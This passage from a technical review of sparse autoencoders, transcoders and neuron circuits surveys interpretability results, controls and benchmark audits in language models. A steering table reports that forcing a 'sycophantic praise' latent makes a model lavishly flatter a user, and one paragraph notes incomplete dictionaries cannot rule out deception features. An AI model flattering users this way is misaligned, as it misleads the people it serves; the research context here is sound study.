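As in the toy models, the encoder can miss a weaker feature when overlapping features occur together. The penalty also makes the latents' values too small, which is called shrinkage. If λ is 0.1, lowering the French latent from 2 to 1.95 reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 to the error. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK version keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation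 and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many are active.

### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the MLP's activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. The transformer had many mixed neurons, including one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

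One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in that script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Among tokens that barely activated it, 25% were in Arabic script. No single neuron responded in the same way. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Deleting the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce text in Arabic script. The SAE's training did not use the model's predictions, so these effects are independent evidence that the latent represents Arabic script.

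Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to test. To assess typical latents, one of the researchers scored a mixed set of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because the examples that activate a mixed neuron most strongly often suggest a single feature. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator couldn't suggest what the unit responded to.

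The sample was small and the annotator was an author, but latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test. A language model read a description of each unit and predicted which tokens the unit promoted. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Latents also recurred more reliably than neurons in a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

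To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. This raised the loss by 21% of the amount that deleting the layer would have, so the SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%. These percentages include the contributions of latents that nobody could interpret and of weak activations that don't fit their latent's label.

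### How many latents, and how many active

An SAE's designer has to choose the number of latents and how many should be active at once, and no known measure gives the right answer for either. Using more active latents improves the reconstruction but makes the description of each activation longer. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, but it wouldn't explain any of them.

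The number of latents affects how finely they divide the text. In the SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, they found three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They call this feature splitting, and suspect that a small dictionary summarizes a larger set of more specific features. If so, the dictionary's exact size matters less, but there may also be no single list of features to find.

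A dictionary also has to be large to include rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured this on SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They searched for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE was more likely than not to have one if the concept's frequency in the training text was at least roughly 1 divided by the number of working latents. On this pattern, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

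About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of these "dead" latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by changing how training starts and adding a loss term that puts dead latents to use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs may still be represented in the reconstruction, since several broader latents can together identify one place. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

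Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

### Latents in deeper models

A one-layer model is an easy case because its MLP acts almost directly on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied multi-layer Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, mostly using the residual stream. They scored each latent by how well its actual activity correlated with the activity that a language model predicted from a written description, much as Bills and colleagues had scored GPT-2's neurons.

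On average, latents scored well above random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents no longer outscored the ICA directions, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Scores also varied considerably between individual latents. The first five in one dictionary, an arbitrary selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The comparison with the stream's coordinates is weak evidence about neurons, since the residual stream has no privileged basis.

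Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents isolate what the model uses for a task. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied latents from that run into the original run until its predictions resembled those of the Vanessa run. In the 410-million-parameter model, copying latents took fewer and smaller changes than copying principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

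Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Because this stream contains the output of all the earlier MLP layers, the latents could have been copies of earlier neurons, but 82% of a random sample of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any earlier neuron. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activity. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents.

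Many latents responded to fairly abstract concepts. One was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so the researchers labelled it "code error". A third responded to the name of a function that adds numbers, and to the name of a function that only calls another to do the adding.

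They tested such labels by steering, which means forcing a latent to a chosen value while the model runs.

| Latent | Forced value, relative to its normal maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times | It produces an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times | It gives the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
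| Addition | 5 times | It gives 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | It lavishly praises a user who claims to have invented an old saying |

The researchers had labelled these latents from the texts that activate them, and the labels correctly predicted the effects of forcing the latents in quite different contexts. A label that fitted the texts by coincidence would probably fail this test. The results show that later layers respond to the direction as expected. But the forced values are far outside the normal range, so the results do not show how much the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

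Deleting a latent that is active at its normal strength gives better evidence on that point. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Templeton and colleagues deleted each active latent in turn and measured how far the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" fell. The two latents with the largest effect represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The most active latents included ones for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone", which are easy to interpret but had less effect on the answer.

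### The price of a reconstruction

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a language model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The same SAE looks much better by the measure used for the one-layer model, the share of loss preserved, on which it scores 98.2%. This measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the whole model, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Bricken and colleagues zeroed only an MLP layer, which does less damage, so their 79% can't be compared with this 98.2%. Even with 16 million latents, the reconstruction lost information that had taken most of GPT-4's training to acquire.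 Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

They warn that scores for written descriptions can also be too high. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the neuron was active, and the test hardly penalised it for also covering many in which the neuron was inactive. Overly broad descriptions become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

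### From activations to computations

An SAE breaks an activation into parts but doesn't show how a layer computes it. Suppose one latent before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames and another after it responds to surnames in general. To find out how the first affects the second, a researcher has to follow the signal through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The strength of the connection depends on which neurons are active, so it can vary between texts.

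Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), dealt with this by replacing the layer. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, with an encoder, a ReLU and a decoder. But an SAE tries to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and tries to produce the layer's output. Its loss is

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output. Once transcoders replace the MLP layers, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is

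(activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

The second factor is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later latent's value before any bias and the ReLU are applied. A researcher can therefore calculate from the weights alone which latents could affect which others, then check which of these connections are active on a particular text. Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights, without looking at any text, to find the tokens that most strongly activate one latent in GPT-2's first layer. These included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent seems to detect eastern European surnames.

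Transcoders were no less interpretable than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at preserving the model's loss for a given number of active latents. However, a transcoder that reproduces a layer's output well may still compute it differently from the original neurons.

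Templeton and colleagues suspected that many features are spread over several layers, which would make layer-by-layer analysis difficult. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, published by Anthropic in March 2025, presented a method designed for such features. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows the active latents and how much each contributed to the others and to the next word. The graph also includes error terms for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. The method treats the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

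A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Other latents, activated by the word "capital", promote the names of capitals, and together with the Texas latents they promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It had identified the state as an intermediate step, which its one-word answer did not show.

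Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing.

Shi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that researchers have used recovered features to steer and edit models and to monitor them for particular concepts. Each of these uses needs only some latents to be reliable, so a latent that tracks one concept well can be useful for monitoring even if most of the dictionary is unreadable.

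### A refutation of the second opacity claim?

Learned latents are the best candidate so far for a set of units that gives a readable account of a network, and one such set would refute the claim that none exists. In a blind comparison, typical latents were readable and typical neurons were not. The labels predict the effect of deleting or forcing a latent, although SAE training never uses the model's output. The method has worked on models ranging from a single layer of 512 neurons to GPT-4, so size alone doesn't make a network unreadable. In the Dallas example, the latents explained how the model reached its answer, and the explanation correctly predicted the result of an intervention.

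This argument assumes that the latents belong to the network and are not by-products of the SAE's training. That may not hold, because SAEs that start from different random weights can find different latents, and one latent can fire in place of another on some inputs. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. The argument also assumes that features are directions that add up, with only a few active at a time. Templeton and colleagues think it quite plausible that some features have several dimensions, and an SAE might represent such a feature as many separate latents.

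A further assumption is that the latents people can interpret are also the ones that preserve the network's behavior. The 79% for the one-layer model doesn't test this, because it comes from running the model with the exact activations of all its latents, whether or not anyone can say what they mean. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which a language model would read the written description of each latent, predict its activation, and feed the prediction back into the network. If the network still worked, the descriptions would explain what it does. They estimated that, with 100,000 latents, this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices.

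The results refute the view that only a large language model's inputs and outputs can be read. The second claim defined in the opening section is stronger, because it holds only if a readable account also reproduces what the network does. For GPT-4, the best published reconstruction fell well short of this even before anyone replaced the latents with descriptions.

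## Tests of whether learned features belong to the network

A latent can be easy to interpret for reasons that have little to do with the network. A dictionary might pick up patterns in the text itself, which it could find in any system that gives different words different activations. An SAE's training also favors some ways of dividing activations over others, whether or not the network divides them that way. Researchers have tested for both problems, with results ranging from reassuring to quite damaging.

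These tests bear on different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

| Level | Claim about a feature | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about it | A decoder predicts it better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A given kind of decoder can recover its value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reads it accurately |
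| 3. Identification | Researchers have found its direction | The direction matches a known one |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The network behaves the same after the swap |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behavior by the claimed route | Deleting or forcing it has the expected effect |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account built from features explains the computation | The account predicts the results of new interventions |

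A claim can hold at one level and fail at another. A decoder may recover a feature's value even though the data don't determine the feature's direction, and a substitute may preserve a network's output while computing it differently. Dictionary learning has succeeded mostly at levels 4 and 5. The claim that latents are the network's own features belongs to level 3, where the evidence is weaker.

### Whether separate runs find the same latents

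If latents are the network's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones, even if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same text in the same order, then paired their latents to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

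Adding more runs helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Shared latents tended to have more accurate descriptions, but some unshared ones were also readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A single run can therefore lack readable latents that appear in another.

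The overlap depends heavily on the training method, so the 30% figure is not a fixed property of language models. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and longer training increased the overlap. In a control by Leask and co-workers, 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE had a close match in another, although these SAEs had only 3,072 latents each. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is discouraging because researchers need large dictionaries to cover rare concepts.

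*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs.

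Two SAEs can find the same plane but divide it into different latents. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, as Engels and co-workers found in GPT-2. One SAE might cover the circle with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count all six as unshared. Finding the same plane helps researchers who want to know what information a layer holds, but it doesn't help someone who has labelled one of the six latents and expects to find it again.

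### Whether larger dictionaries reach basic units

One latent for base64 became three in a larger dictionary, which raises the question of whether such feature splitting ever ends. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

One test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete adds latents from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, and adding latents of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's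 average error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23.

A bigger dictionary is more complete, but its latents may be less atomic. Suppose a network has features for three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each feature, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination of color and shape, uses only one, so a sparsity penalty can favor the larger dictionary even though it adds no information.

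Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

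The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, though, and the experiment used only the SAE's weights, so it did not test whether GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining these parts. A network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germany simply because the concepts are related, as the directions for "dog" and "cat" were in AlexNet.

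Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This is reasonable, since a latent that reliably detects insecure code is useful even if another training run would have divided the subject differently. But accepting this view means giving up the more ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features and checking that none of them serves to deceive, because a feature's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

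### SAEs with random parts

If an SAE whose directions are mostly random scores as well as a trained one, the score can't show that training found the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this control on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs with 73,728 latents. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the encoder's directions. They trained everything else normally.

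The table gives their results for one type of SAE at one layer. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier could recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from one or five latents. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
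|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the automated test of written descriptions, the SAE with the near-random decoder scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. This seriously weakens the argument that readable latents prove an SAE has found a network's features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

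The controls perform less well than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the trained SAE with scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, but those scores come from different controls, and no single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The requirement that a direction stay near its random start is also loose. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can learn a good deal within the limit. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, although the editing score was still 0.68.

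Some tests do separate trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and co-workers in which a model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. An SAE with a random fixed decoder gave markedly worse control over the model's answer than trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

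They also tested identification directly, on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the directions. One of them came within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of just three. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With some features much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence for level 3, but how badly identification fails depends on the training method. (TopK had no such advantage over its random controls on Gemma.)

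### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Another control uses the same SAE method but replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Heap and co-workers did this for language models and reported the result in the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A transformer with random weights still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a word or a group of words. People can interpret that latent because they understand the text. A high description score can therefore reflect information that was already in the input, so it supports level 1 at most.

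The random-network control works better when the test concerns something a network has to compute. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and co-workers trained transformers on written lists of chess moves, which never state where the pieces are, and measured how much of the board they could reconstruct from SAE latents. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1 on the trained network and 0.01 on a random one. On a second measure, how well single latents matched properties of the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. These latents clearly depend on what the network learned. But linear probes trained with labels scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs captured less of the information about the board than the activations contain.

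### Latents with gaps

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it. This reveals false alarms but not misses, where a text contains the labelled feature and the latent stays inactive. Chanin and co-workers showed that the sparsity penalty can reward misses, an effect they call absorption.

A network might have one feature for words that start with S and another, in a perpendicular direction, for the word "short". The word "sun" then has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each feature must use both latents to represent "short", so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2.

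Now let the second latent's decoder point along (0.71, 0.71), so that it represents both properties, and let the first latent's encoder subtract the "short" feature from the S feature. Nothing changes for "sun". For "short", the first latent's activation is 1 − 1 = 0, and the second latent reconstructs (1, 1) alone with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are still exact, but the penalty for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore favors an S latent that does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S. The latent's label still looks correct, because every text that activates it contains a word starting with S.

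Chanin and co-workers found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words starting with S mostly agreed with a linear probe for the same property, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word did. Deleting the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Deletion no longer had this effect once they had removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along the S probe. This is good level 5 evidence that the "short" latent carried the S information in place of the general S latent. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. The measurements cover only first letters and depend on hand-set thresholds.

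Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether latents respond to texts similar to those that activate them. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. The SAE had a million latents and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with excellent description scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, people judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so most failures came from the latents rather than the generated texts. Low sensitivity was therefore uncommon among the readable latents tested, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare latents, and average sensitivity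 fell as SAEs grew wider.

Absorption occurs in the "short" example even though the features are perpendicular and there is no superposition, so it is a fault of the sparsity objective and doesn't count against the theory. It may also be avoidable. Of seven SAE designs, only Matryoshka SAEs showed no worsening of absorption between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. They train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, but this imposes a hierarchy in advance that the network may not use.

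### The unexplained remainder

Every SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained. Engels and co-workers fitted a curve relating this remainder to SAE size for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Their formula gives about 31% unexplained variance for an SAE with 16,000 latents and about 22% for one with a million, and it levels off at 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone had trained, and a better method might get below it.

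The error SAEs leave when they reconstruct activations is partly systematic. A linear formula applied to the original activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Large and small SAEs also did badly on mostly the same words. One possible explanation is that part of what a layer represents is active nearly all the time, and a sparsity penalty discourages SAEs from representing it. Engels and co-workers proposed such a dense component but did not isolate it.

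Unexplained variance is a poor measure of unexplained behavior and can overstate or understate it. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and co-workers found an SAE that used 593 latents to represent the direction with the most variance, even though changing that direction had no effect on the model's output after the first position in the text. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for the same direction.

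Attribution graphs give a more relevant estimate because they show how much of the influence on the answer passes through the error terms. In an 18-layer model, this share was 39% with cross-layer transcoders and 63% with single-layer transcoders. With the error terms included, the replacement reproduces the original model exactly on the prompt, but only because those terms add back whatever the latents missed, so the match is not evidence for level 6. The Dallas experiment is better evidence because the result of swapping Texas for California matched the graph's prediction, but the experiment covers only one chain of reasoning.

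### Whether latents help with practical tasks

If latents match concepts that the network uses, they should help with tasks such as detecting a concept. Kantamneni, Engels and co-workers tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose four conditions in which a ready-made set of concepts should help: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents won on some data sets, but in all four conditions they did worse on average than logistic regression, a simple standard method. Adding these classifiers to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain.

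In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Wu and co-workers found a similar pattern in steering. They scored methods from 0 to 2 on how well each could bring a concept into a model's text without spoiling the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165.

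These results are strong evidence about how useful SAEs are, but fairly weak evidence about whether SAEs identify the network's own features. A classifier trained on labels can fit exactly the category its designers had in mind, while the network's own features may divide the subject differently. Some of the steering gap also came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose them, SAEs performed nearly as well as a method that retrains part of the model, though still worse than prompting.

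SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody has labels for the concept. Marks and co-workers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so the classifier could rely on either and the labels could not separate them. A person then inspected the 67 latents that most affected the classifier's output and deleted the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while deleting 55 random latents left it unchanged. This is among the best results for SAEs at level 5, and it does not depend on the 67 latents being the only correct way to divide the network.

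### How reliable the measurements are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked their scores during training, and applied some of them to artificial data with known features. Two tests, both based on deleting latents associated with a concept, failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. One of them ranked a dictionary of the true features, with exactly correct values, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. In a comparison of four similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

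The audit affects how far the earlier results can be trusted. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. In the comparison with random parts, the trained SAE led the best control by 0.029. With five latents the threshold is 0.012, and the trained SAE led by 0.052. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE and Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. Still, trained and random SAEs may appear equal partly because the test misses small differences. The negative result on classification is better supported, because the test based on Kantamneni's 113 tasks was the most reliable in the audit.

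An SAE latent can have the correct direction for a feature and still not activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if a latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign, as is common. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 were never active. In GPT-2, with a lower similarity threshold, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent. One of those latents was never active when its concept was present, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

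In the poor SAE, many latents were silent because others beat them in the TopK selection. The other cause, which better training doesn't remove, is the antipodal pairs of superposition theory. If two features point in opposite directions, a latent for the first also matches the second perfectly when the sign is ignored. But when the second feature is present, the latent's reading is negative and the encoder sets it to zero. Comparing signed directions would have ruled out these matches. Bal found that deleting such a latent had no effect on the second feature, while pushing the activations along the latent's direction changed that feature strongly and specifically. A researcher could therefore use the latent to steer the second feature but not to detect it.

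## The neuron reconsidered as a unit of analysis

As evidence of problems with latents accumulated, some researchers rechecked how much worse neurons were. They found, among other things, that one common test of neurons had measured something else.

### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B choose the right form of a verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence templates, some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

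To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and ran the model. If *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, the faithfulness of the set is

(*m* with only these neurons − *m* with none) / (*m* with all neurons − *m* with none)

If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons working, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the preference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the circuits they built from SAE latents. The 200 includes some neurons counted twice because they matter at two positions in the sentence. The attention layers ran as normal, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

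The largest improvement came when Arora and colleagues measured MLP activations before the output projection instead of after it, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Each MLP layer in this model computes 14,336 neuron activations, then multiplies them by the output projection matrix to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated those 4,096 outputs as the neurons. No nonlinearity acts on the outputs separately, so they have no privileged basis, and a single real neuron can affect all of them. Preserving that neuron's effect may therefore take thousands of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found a similar reduction in circuit size in two Gemma 2 models from Google.

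The rest came from a better way of ranking neurons. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes with that activation. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to *m*, the estimated effect is 1. In a nonlinear network the gradient varies as the activation changes, so a method called integrated gradients averages it over several intermediate points. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

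Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP. When computing gradients, this method freezes the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention patterns, at their values for the current sentence. The remaining calculation consists of sums and products. Multiplying each factor in a product by its gradient counts the result twice. For 3 × 2 = 6, it gives 6 for each factor, a total of 12, so RelP halves each estimate. The final tests used the original network with nothing frozen.

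The SAE circuits also had the advantage of being allowed to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit whenever it ranked high enough, although nobody can interpret what that error contains. The neuron circuits did not need such a unit because neurons are the model's own parts and leave no reconstruction error.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The same team repeated the best-known example from attribution graphs, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method traced the answer to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model.

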